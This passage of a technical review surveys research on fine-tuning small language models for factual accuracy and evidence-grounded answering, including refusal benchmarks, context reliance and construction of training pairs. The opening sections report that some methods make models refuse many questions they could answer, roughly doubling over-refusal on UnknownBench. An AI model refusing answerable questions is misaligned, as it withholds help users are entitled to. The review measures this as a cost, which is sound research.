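| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the model more accurate partly by making it write less. The model refused half the biography requests, and its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this version of the score counts every refusal as fully supported. Without the refusals, the average is about 52. The comparison between the two rewriting methods is also uneven because a newer GPT model prepared the data for Recall Rewrite.

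OLMo 3 7B gave similar results. Recall Rewrite raised its share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, where refusals rose from 3 to 120. The official OLMo model, which went through more stages of training, scored lower than the Recall Rewrite model on WildHalu (78.5%) and higher on biographies (51.8%).

UnknownBench tests refusal directly. Half of its questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise or mention something that does not exist. This even split lets readers calculate the over-refusal rate from the published precision and recall.

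| UnknownBench part (Qwen 3 4B) | Unanswerable questions refused: original targets | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Over-refusal: original targets | Over-refusal: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Altered real questions (RefuNQ) | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the best F1 on all three parts (68.7, 68.8 and 69.9, against 67.4, 56.4 and 58.0 for the original targets), but it roughly doubled over-refusal. The model refused to answer nearly half of the altered questions it could have answered. Evidence Rewrite had lower F1 than the original targets on all three parts (66.2, 51.8 and 56.9).

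These comparisons change several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of factual claims in the answers that were known. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the trained model's claims in biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Half-unknown targets were thus about as harmful as wholly unknown ones, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline as the unknown share rose.

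Refusals on biographies fell even more sharply, from 214 to 13 to 4, although every training set contained the same 302 refusals. A likely reason is that a model can learn when to refuse only if the training examples answer questions whose facts it knows and refuse questions whose facts it doesn't. If the answers also contain unknown facts, the model can't learn to refuse based on whether it knows the facts.

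### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. One explanation is that new facts overwrite old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of fictional people, then fine-tuned them on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop. The models' attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers, where a model stores associations between names and facts.

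Kaplan and colleagues investigated which old facts a model is likely to lose when it learns new ones. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of fictional places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million facts about realistic names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about codes lowered it by at most four. A shortage of storage space would not explain this gap, because it would have affected both about equally. With 10,000 facts, names that were part word and part code caused an intermediate drop.

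To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that looks up each fact by a vector k representing the name. In this simplified account, learning a fact about a new place j changes the score of an answer for an old place h by

change = (learning rate) × (a term for the answers) × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩

The last factor, the inner product, is large when the model represents the two names similarly. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes it more likely to say that Milan is in Greece. Teaching it that a random code is in Greece has little effect on what it says about Milan.

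Fine-tuning can also make a model apply new facts to subjects where they make no sense. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model wrote that polluted water "can also be vermilion". Across 1,320 such passages, this spread was common when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and rare when the probability was higher. The key words in most of an organisation's private facts would probably fall below that threshold.

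Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace the errors to the model's attention. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on questions about fictional people in which every fact about one attribute, such as a person's university, was unknown to the model. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had known, and it attended less to the name in the question. A few unknown facts did more harm when they were the only examples of an attribute than when they were mixed with known ones. The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Scores fell by 16.6 points on a reasoning task with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7 points on one with the same meaning in different words. This is consistent with a 2024 result by Ghosal and colleagues, summarised in *PRISM* (2026), that training on poorly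 stored facts can suppress subject-specific cues, so that the model gives a generic but plausible answer.

Dang and colleagues' account conflicts with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed. One model was pre-trained on general text and the other was trained only on biographies, so each finding may hold for its own kind of model. Dang and colleagues' test of cause and effect gave mixed results. When they penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model made fewer errors on real-world questions, but its attention to the names in those questions fell further.

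As a remedy, they trained a model on unknown facts and finished with a small batch of known ones. When the batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave lower accuracy. The final batch improved accuracy even on attributes it did not cover. Unrelated examples could not have restored facts that the earlier training had erased, so at least some of the damage must be to recall rather than storage.

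Overwriting and interference do not rule out that the model also learns to guess. Kaplan and colleagues argue that guessing is not the cause because training on random codes did so little harm, even though it included just as many answers the model could not have known. But they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered that question correctly before, and a model that has learned to guess can still get such questions right. Guessing would show up on questions whose answers the model never knew, and results on such questions from Kang and colleagues and from Becker and colleagues support the guessing explanation.

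The explanations therefore mostly concern different errors, and guessing is probably the more serious one for a small model. The one-billion-parameter model that Calderon and colleagues tested had learned few facts, so it had little to forget and many opportunities to guess. Self-distillation protects the facts a model has learned, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it also makes the model less likely to invent facts it hasn't learned.

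## What changes in a model when evidence is part of the training input

Self-distillation and filtered targets help a model that has to answer from memory. Adding the evidence to the training input changes what the model can learn from the same target. For a question q and a target answer y, the SFT loss without evidence is

L_closed = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and with evidence e in the input it is

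L_open = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, e, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To predict an answer without evidence, the model has to store the answer in its weights. When evidence is supplied, the model can also lower L_open by learning to copy or combine that text, so it can store less information. It could still memorise the answers, so only experiments can show which it does.

### Training with relevant and irrelevant evidence

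In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) varied only how useful the evidence was during training. They took multiple-choice questions on law, health, economics and psychology from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark. For each subject, they used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 80% of the questions, then tested them on the rest.

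Every training question came with eight one-sentence "documents" written by a Gemini model. In one version of the training set, all eight were on topic and supported the correct answer. In another, four were on topic and four came from a different subject. In the third, all eight came from the other subject, so a law question might follow eight sentences about health. The test questions came with eight sentences supporting the correct answer, eight steering towards a wrong one, or none. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four subjects.

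| Model | Evidence at test time | Before fine-tuning | Trained with 0 of 8 on topic | Trained with 4 of 8 on topic | Trained with 8 of 8 on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7% | 47.7% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 23.4% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Misleading | 15.3% | 25.6% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Supporting | 82.2% | 81.2% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
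| Qwen3 4B | None | 50.0% | 54.4% | 51.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Misleading | 34.6% | 39.0% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Supporting | 85.6% | 84.1% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 57.9% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Misleading | 37.3% | 41.5% | 23.6% | 23.5% |

Models trained on relevant evidence did better when the test evidence was helpful and worse when it was missing or misleading. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern context addiction. The benefit was largest for the smallest model. When given supporting evidence at test time, it scored 26 points higher if it had been trained on relevant evidence than if it had been trained on irrelevant sentences. Training on irrelevant sentences made this model worse at using good evidence than it was before fine-tuning, presumably because it learned to ignore the documents.

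The loss of knowledge was modest. When answering without evidence, the 0.6B model scored 23.4% before training and 23.2% after training on relevant evidence, whereas training on irrelevant sentences raised its score by five points. The 14B model fell from 63.5% to 58.4% after training on relevant evidence. As the training evidence became more relevant, unaided accuracy declined by a statistically significant amount in four of the five model sizes, all except the 8B.

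A model trained with eight sentences in every input might also do worse without them because the input looks unfamiliar. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the no-evidence test with eight irrelevant sentences in front of each question. The models trained on relevant evidence scored within half a point of their earlier results, and 3.7 to 7.5 points below the models trained on irrelevant sentences. The unfamiliar format therefore explains almost none of the gap, which suggests that the models trained on relevant evidence had stored less information.

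The scores with misleading evidence measure factuality, so a model that faithfully chooses the answer its eight sentences support gets no credit when those sentences are wrong. A company that wants answers to follow its leave policy would want much of this "addiction", which does harm mainly when the policy is out of date. The experiment also measured only multiple-choice accuracy, not fabrication in free text. The models could not decline to answer, and the scoring could not detect an unsupported detail added to a correct answer.

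### Why the weights can hold less

To explain the pattern, Uzunoglu and colleagues define a "parametric information frontier", I_k(ρ). It is the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must hold for the model's expected error to stay at or below ρ, given an input of size k. They prove that if a longer input of size m contains the shorter one, then

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with the longer input can ignore the extra text and do exactly what the model with the shorter input did, using the same weights, so it never needs to store more. It may need to store less if the extra text carries some of the information it would otherwise have to store. The same reasoning applies when a developer adds evidence to a bare question. However, this does not guarantee that training will find a solution that stores less.

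Measurements taken during training suggest that adding evidence shifts learning toward the model's attention modules. Each layer of these models has an attention module and a feed-forward network, and researchers associate stored facts with the feed-forward network. Each training step computes a gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to each weight. Uzunoglu and colleagues divided the average gradient size in the feed-forward networks by that in the attention modules, so a lower ratio means the gradients in attention were relatively larger. The ratio was lower when training included eight relevant sentences than when it used the questions and answers alone. This was true in all 20 combinations of model and subject, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

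A shift in gradients does not show that attention causes the greater reliance on evidence. To test whether it does, the researchers retrained the three smallest models on relevant evidence, updating only the attention modules or only the feed-forward networks. The table shows how many points higher or lower the attention-only versions scored.

| Model | Supporting evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
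|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +4.5 | −1.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +9.0 | −1.9 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.2 | −2.9 | −12.0 |

With supporting or misleading evidence, all the differences are statistically significant, but without evidence only the 4B result is significant. The results are consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that attention-only training taught a model almost no new facts. For a developer who supplies the facts in documents, the drawback of such training is that it makes the model easier to mislead.

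Useful text in the input does not always have this effect. Models seem to rely on it when reading it is easier than learning the rule behind the task. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch on artificial tasks, with varying numbers of worked examples in the input. With more examples, the models relied on them more for operations on bits and strings, but not for digit-by-digit arithmetic. For a simple cipher, reliance changed only at the longest input. The average gradient shrank only in the tasks where reliance grew, which they interpret as a sign that using the examples was the simpler solution there.

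### The same training with free-form answers

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in models that write their own answers. They fine-tuned three base models on about 29,000 examples, once with relevant passages and once without, then tested the resulting models on 11 question sets that included passages. On most of these sets, an answer counted as correct if it contained the right information anywhere.

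| Base model | Average, trained without passages | Average, trained with passages | Conflict questions, trained without passages | Conflict questions, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Gains were largest on the conflict questions, which come with passages that contradict well-known facts. When the test questions had no passages, the models trained with passages did worse than the others. These scores do not measure fabrication.

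Lee and colleagues also recorded which part of the text received the most attention as the Llama 3.1 models generated each token. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with passages, compared with 23.6% in the other model, which attended mostly to its own earlier words. They also compared each model's internal states with and without a passage in the input. The average similarity was 0.55 for the model trained with passages and 0.83 for the other, so the passage changed the first model's internal states much more.

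These gains depend on leaving the passage out of the loss. Lee and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the passage tokens as well as the answer tokens. With the passages placed in the instruction, its average score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, and its score on the conflict questions fell from 72.1 to 33.6. Their explanation is that predicting the passage encourages the model to store it. Before starting a run, a developer should therefore check which tokens the training program includes in the loss.

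### When the model already knows the answer

Evidence in the input may have little effect if the model can produce the target without it. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that Einstein loved playing the violin, paired with a question asking which instrument he played. A model that already knows this can ignore the passage. If the passage and question are about an unknown person named Emmy, the model has to use the passage to answer. The paper calls examples like Emmy's context-critical.

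Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general instruction datasets. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on inputs that contradicted what the models remembered, and measured the share of outputs that followed the input. For Llama 2 7B on the TULU dataset, this share rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. A developer who watched only the standard benchmarks would miss the decline, even though one of those benchmarks, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension.

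The explanation is that different examples dominate the loss at different stages of training. At first, the context-critical examples have the highest loss, so they push the model most strongly to attend to the passage. Once the model can find those answers in the passage, the remaining loss comes increasingly from examples like Einstein's, and the model can lower it further by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, attention to the passage rises after one training step and falls after the next. They also showed that training can store the answer to a context-critical example in the weights, after which the model no longer needs the passage. A company that trains for many epochs on the same few policies runs this risk.

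Several experiments on Llama 2 7B tested other explanations. Removing the examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorised the relevant facts during fine-tuning. The decline also occurred when every training example included a passage, and even when the model was trained on SQuAD, whose passages contain the answers word for word. When Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the passage, reliance on the input barely fell with the general instruction data and did not fall at all with SQuAD.

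An evidence-grounded pair therefore has to contain something the model has not already learned. The exam questions that Uzunoglu and colleagues used probably met this condition often, since the untrained 0.6B model answered fewer than a quarter of them unaided. To check for it, a developer can compute L_closed for each pair with the base model and discard the pairs with the lowest values. A question about the carry-over limit would probably pass, but one asking what annual leave means would not.

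Formatting input as a conversation can also make a model use it less well. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and most made more errors after being tuned to follow instructions. Removing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, eliminated much of this decline. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could still retrieve the sentence, but they attended less to text marked as the user's.

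Wang and colleagues trace this bias to training data in which answers seldom depend on what the user supplied. By their measure of attention, only 10% of the instructions in the ShareGPT dataset depended on it, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. To correct this, they added a special token to those instructions during training and to every question during testing. This raised the SQuAD score of TinyLlama 1.1B, trained on ShareGPT, from 59.7% to 62.1%. For Llama 2 7B trained on the same data, retrieval of the hidden sentence rose from 33.8% to 70.1%, but a general measure of answer quality fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10.

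More recent results suggest that the problem depends on how the evidence is written. *Rewired or Gated* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The tuned models followed a false statement much less often when it was a terse substitution with no supporting text. When it came in a coherent passage, both kinds of model followed it 88% to 100% of the time. A complete policy document resembles the coherent passages, so a current model may rely on it more than the older studies imply. But Goyal and colleagues also found a decline with coherent passages, though in models from 2023.

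### Evidence that contradicts what the model remembers

To make counterfactual training data, a developer changes a fact in the passage and makes the same change in the target, so the model cannot answer correctly from memory. If the passage names Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, the target is "Chiang Mai". A model that answers "Bangkok" from memory gets a high loss, and the easiest way to lower it is to use the passage. For the leave policy, a developer could write versions with carry-over limits of three, five and eight days, each paired with its own answer, so that no single memorized number would fit all three.

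*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) describes an early method that trains a model on a mix of counterfactual and irrelevant passages. With fewer counterfactual passages, the model followed its evidence less, and with fewer irrelevant ones, it was more easily distracted. Mislabelled examples, such as those whose targets did not follow from the passage, also did harm. When the data contained few such errors, the model learned to follow its evidence well even without counterfactual passages. Accurate targets may therefore matter as much as counterfactual passages.

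Training on false statements could lead the model to reproduce them as facts. Lee and colleagues tested this by training models on counterfactual answers with and without supporting passages. The model trained without passages memorised more of the false answers and lost more of its original knowledge than the one trained with them. The model trained with passages also answered better when a test question came with a passage. Including evidence in the input therefore gives some protection against the damage that closed-book training on unfamiliar facts can cause.

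Counterfactual data can also teach a model to copy names from its input, which is easier than judging whether the input answers the question. In a synthetic experiment in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), a model soon learned to repeat whichever name appeared in the counterfactual premise. It never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, although these were as common in training as the other kinds.

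The benefits may not carry over to other tasks either. When Goyal and colleagues added counterfactual examples equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset, the model followed altered biographies more often. It did no better when told to end a famous quotation with a different word, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. They attribute the fall to counterfactual training discouraging answers that agree with memory, which hurts on SQuAD because its passages are true. Adding 1% counterfactual examples to a different dataset did not significantly change accuracy on SQuAD but brought little benefit.

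A more complex system, described in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), avoided this loss. It removes irrelevant sentences, marks those that conflict with the model's memory and trains the model to attend to them. Exact match for Qwen3 8B rose from 64.2% to 94.3% on simple questions with counterfactual passages, and from 44.9% to 55.7% on SQuAD. Because the system combines several changes, the results do not show how much the counterfactual data contributed.

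### Missing and wrong evidence

The experiments support using training pairs in which the evidence is relevant and the target answer follows from it, but the base model could not have predicted that answer from the question alone. Counterfactual pairs strengthen the effect, but they need irrelevant passages alongside them so that copying does not always produce the right answer. Even well-chosen pairs make the model more dependent on the quality of its documents.

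*Task Matters* (2025) concludes that greater reliance on the input can help with some tasks but harms those where the model's own knowledge should take priority. A company answering questions about its internal rules loses little, because a small model knows almost nothing about them anyway, while a general assistant that often has to answer without documents loses more. Training on documents can also damage other skills. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), it made the seven-billion-parameter model Vicuna more faithful but reduced its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. A large drop remained when only answers of similar length were compared.

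One way to limit the loss is to include training examples without passages. Lee and colleagues varied the share of examples with passages while keeping the total number fixed, and an even split gave the best balance. They did slightly better with two models, sending questions with passages to the model trained on passages and all other questions to the model trained without them. This scored 56.7 on average, compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model. A version with LoRA showed a similar trend, so an organisation could store one base model and switch between two small sets of added weights.

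Switching in this way depends only on whether the input contains a passage, so a question that the retrieved passages cannot answer would still go to the model trained to rely on them. In the test by Uzunoglu and colleagues with eight irrelevant sentences, the models trained on relevant evidence did no better than they did with no evidence. They also had no practice in declining to answer, because every question in their training had an answer.

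## How evidence-grounded training pairs are built

Most organisations that want to fine-tune a model on their own documents have no question-answer pairs for those documents and have to build them. A larger model, called the teacher, usually does most of the writing.

### From a document to a training example

The developer first chooses passages about as long as those the search system will return in use. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) cut financial filings into passages of 400 to 600 tokens, at natural breaks where possible. Their banking model has 12 billion parameters, slightly more than most definitions of small allow. The developer should also set aside whole documents for testing. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) found that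 a public question set on Abu Dhabi's financial rules drew its training and test questions from overlapping documents, so a model could have trained on the passage that answered a test question.

The teacher then reads a passage and writes a question that the passage answers. *TriageRAG* (2026) requires the answer to appear word for word in the passage and have at most eight words, and the question must not contain it. A model also tries to answer the question from that passage alone, to check whether the passage is enough. Teachers tend to write longer questions than people do. In the banking project, questions written in a single step averaged 19.6 words, compared with 9.9 for real customers' questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues added a step that rewrites questions in the style of real ones (for example, "min credit score for mortgage"), and the average fell to 8.9 words.

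Developers then add distractors, because a real search returns irrelevant passages along with useful ones. Katerenchuk and colleagues added three to seven from similar documents and varied the position of the gold passage, since models attend more to the beginning and end of a long input. Deußer and colleagues took distractors from their own search system, so the model trained on the same near misses it would receive in use. They also warn that in regulations, a passage close to the gold one is often a second valid answer. Treating such a passage as a distractor makes the target incomplete.

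The teacher writes the target from the question and the gold passage, and a checker compares each claim with that passage. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool that turns a PDF into training pairs, scores how well each answer is grounded in its source and rejects those below a threshold. It can use a separate model as the judge, so that the teacher does not grade its own work leniently. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to repair faulty text instead of rejecting it, by removing incorrect claims from training documents and merging the remaining ones into new text.

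Finally, the developer puts the example into the format the model will receive in use. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes training inputs built with the same search system and layout as the test inputs. The training program then masks everything except the target, so only the target's tokens count toward the loss.

Here is a complete pair for the leave policy, with a passage about flexible working hours as the distractor.

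| Part | Text | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer from the passages and quote the sentence you rely on. If they do not contain the answer, say so. | No |
| Distractor | Flexitime policy. Employees may carry up to 15 hours of flexitime into the next month and must use them within three months. | No |
| Gold passage | Leave policy. Full-time employees receive 25 days of paid annual leave per calendar year. They may carry up to five unused days into the next year and must use them by 31 March. Leave of more than ten consecutive days needs a manager's approval. | No |
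| Question | how many leave days can i carry over | No |
| Target | The leave policy states: "They may carry up to five unused days into the next year and must use them by 31 March." You can carry over up to five days, and you must use them by 31 March. | Yes |

The distractor shares much of its wording with the gold passage, so the model cannot find the answer by looking for "carry up to". A second pair could ask about flexitime, with the leave policy as the distractor and "15 hours" as the answer.

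Suppose the teacher's draft had ended with "Any days left after that are lost." The policy doesn't specify what happens to unused days, and some employers pay them out, so the checker should mark the sentence as unsupported even though it sounds like a consequence of the deadline. The developer should then delete it, because training on it would make the model more likely to add unsupported details.

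### The RAFT recipe

Many current recipes derive from retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), which Zhang, Patil and colleagues introduced in *RAFT* (2024). With Q for the question, D* for the gold passage, D₁ to Dₖ for distractors and A* for the target, they built two kinds of example:

share P of the examples: Q + D* + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*

the remaining 1 − P: Q + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*

The target is an explanation of how the documents lead to the answer, with word-for-word quotes from them between special markers. For example, one question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Its target includes a quoted passage linking the family to the Oberoi Group, then one placing the group's head office in Delhi, and ends with "Delhi". GPT-4 wrote these explanations from the question, the documents and the verified answer.

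RAFT's examples without a gold passage have the same target as they would have with it. Zhang and colleagues write that this compels the model to memorise answers. These examples are not evidence-grounded, because nothing in the input supports the target, and they resemble the closed-book training that can teach a model to guess. Memorising is less of a problem in RAFT's intended setting, where the model is tested on the same collection of documents it was trained on. A company that changes its leave policy every year has good reason to avoid it, because memorised answers would go out of date. Deußer and colleagues kept the gold passage in 70% of their examples, but told the teacher model to say when the documents did not answer the question, so the target could be a refusal when evidence was missing.

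Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the recipe on Llama 2 7B. Training on answers with reasoning and quotations gave better results than training on bare answers on four of five test sets. The gain was 9.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, and 14.9 points on questions about the Hugging Face model library. On the fifth test set, the results were 1.6 points worse. The best share of examples with a gold passage was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the test set, so the experiments don't show that leaving the passage out of some examples generally helps. Training with only the gold passage often gave worse results than training with distractors as well. The best number of distractors ranged from one to three, though the main experiments used four.

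Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the experiment with the gold passage in every example. For Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA, training on targets that included reasoning raised exact match by 10.7 points when the test input included distractors, but by only 1.8 points when it contained just the gold passages. This suggests that writing out the reasoning mainly helps the model pick the right passage. Both studies scored whether the final answer was correct and did not count unsupported statements in the reasoning.

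### Correct and misleading documents

A passage that answers the question wrongly, such as a report from a company with a similar name or an expired policy, is harder to ignore than a distractor on another subject. For *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news and technical reports. Each has a question, one correct passage, one misleading passage written by GPT-4o, and an answer that GPT-4o wrote from the correct passage alone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the examples for 20 steps, about one pass through the data.

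GPT-4o also judged the results. It marked an answer as accurate if it contained no details beyond those in the correct passage, even if the answer was only partial. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.0% to 98.2% on a test set of about 165 questions, reducing the number of faulty answers from 38 to three. The model had received the same instruction to use only the supplied information before fine-tuning, so this gain was in addition to any effect of the instruction. A version that marked the passages with XML tags performed about the same, reaching 97.0%, or two more faulty answers.

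An answer taken from the misleading passage is faithful to part of the supplied evidence, so this experiment tests how well the model chooses between sources more than whether it avoids fabrication. It is also unclear how the model chooses. GPT-4o wrote every misleading passage in the training and test data, while the correct ones came from existing documents, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Lee, Lin and Tan acknowledge that generated passages may differ from real search errors. An expired leave policy reads like a current one except for its date, so to teach a model to use the date, a developer would need pairs of real old and new policies with the dates left in.

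### Who should write the pairs

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compares sources of training data for a model that answers questions from a Samsung television manual. Crowdworkers had written 534 training questions but no answers, so Llama 3 8B, the model to be fine-tuned, wrote the answers. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o also each wrote 416 question-answer pairs, two for each of the 208 manual sections that the crowdworkers' questions covered.

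GPT-4o then labelled each answer in the model-written pairs as good or as having a particular kind of error, such as a hallucination or an omission, before rewriting the faulty answers with as few changes as possible. For the crowdsourced questions, Lewis and colleagues compared this procedure with manual correction and no correction.

They measured the average share of supported claims on 50 test questions. Three linguistics PhD students also judged 100 answers, half of them to online forum questions that often could not be answered from the manual.

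| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Claims supported | Answers with a hallucination, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 90.8% | 13 |
| Crowd questions, uncorrected answers | 88.0% | – |
| Crowd questions, corrected by hand | 88.1% | 14 |
| Crowd questions, corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 |
| Pairs written by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 |
| Pairs written by Llama 3 8B | 92.1% | 7 |
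| Pairs written by Llama 3 8B, plus 100 refusals | 94.6% | 6 |

Training on the crowd's questions did not reduce hallucination. The model-written pairs did better, but the fall from 13 to 7 in 100 answers could be due to chance. Only the number of good answers, which includes proper refusals, improved significantly over the untrained model, rising from 75 to 91 with the last training set. Shorter answers do not explain the lower hallucination counts, because models trained on the 416 model-written pairs gave answers at least 39% longer on average than models trained on the crowd's questions.

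A model wrote the answers in both the human and model datasets, and people wrote only the questions in the human one. The crowd's questions had more varied wording and were less predictable to Llama 3. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this variety added noise, whereas the model-written pairs consistently matched their passages. That is plausible, since a passage is more likely to contain a complete answer to a question written from it.

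Surprisingly, Llama 3 also learned as much from its own pairs as from those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Training a model on its own output is called self-training, and training it on a stronger model's output is called distillation. Lewis and colleagues compared the two methods again on the 534 crowd questions, which neither model had seen in training. The share of supported claims was 88.8% after self-training and 89.6% after distillation, and the difference was not significant.

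Their explanation is that a model learns better from text resembling what it would write itself. During training, it predicts each token after the target's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own words. An unfamiliar style widens this gap, known as exposure bias. To test the idea, they measured perplexity (PP), which is higher the more a text surprises a model. For each passage c, they compared the question and answer written by GPT-4o, (q_G, a_G), with those written by Llama, (q_L, a_L):

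ΔPP = PP(q_G, a_G | c) − PP(q_L, a_L | c)

They used these differences to make two training sets, each with half its pairs from GPT-4o and half from Llama. One set contained the pairs most familiar to Llama 3 relative to the alternative, and the other contained the least familiar. Training on the familiar set led to 91.0% supported claims, compared with 88.3% for the unfamiliar set, a significant difference. This supports the explanation, although the less familiar pairs may also have been worse in other ways.

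Lewis and colleagues measured each pair's familiarity while the model had the passage in its input. The preference for familiar pairs therefore need not conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that training on answers the model already knows can weaken its reliance on documents. A good pair can be predictable with the passage (low L_open) and unpredictable without it (high L_closed). Selecting pairs by both measures would be a reasonable next experiment.

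Self-training in this study still relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to correct the pairs that Llama wrote. When Llama 3 70B corrected the answers to the crowd's questions instead, the trained model scored 82.0%, lower than with no correction. Correction by hand made almost no difference. With 50 test questions, these results are too uncertain to show how much correction helps, but they suggest that a weak corrector can make the trained model worse.

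Every checker misses some unsupported claims. If a teacher adds one to each of 100 targets in a set of 1,000, a judge as good as those in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* will leave 26 to 30 of them in the training data. The recheck of RAGTruth showed that careful human readers also miss small additions. Requiring a quotation helps because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the passage, but the teacher can still add an unsupported claim in the next sentence.

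### Answers the model can guess

A fully supported target can still teach the wrong habit if the model can get it right without reading the evidence. In *Dynamic Semantic Tags Reduce Hallucinations in Small-LLM Post-Training*, Vidyarthi, Pimpalgaonkar and colleagues from the financial software company Intuit and its partner Bespoke Labs describe the companies' own product, SEEWHY, which explains why a recommended credit card suits a particular customer. Most cards in Intuit's logs have no annual fee. According to the companies, a model fine-tuned on those logs learned to state a $0 fee too often, and more confidently than before. They do not say how much its accuracy fell.

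To fix this, they use a program to generate artificial customers and cards, with fees and interest rates spread evenly over the full range so that no single value is a good guess. Descriptions generated later must agree with those values. A teacher model then writes an explanation for each case, and automatic checks discard explanations with inconsistent values or the wrong structure.

The tags in the title mark every value that must be exact. In a comparison of two cards, separate tags identify the annual fees of card 1 and card 2 in both the input and the explanation. The companies hypothesize that the model learns to find the tag and copy the value inside it. The tags also let a simple program compare each stated value with the database before the customer sees the answer. This check catches a wrong fee inside a tag but misses invented benefits that aren't tagged.

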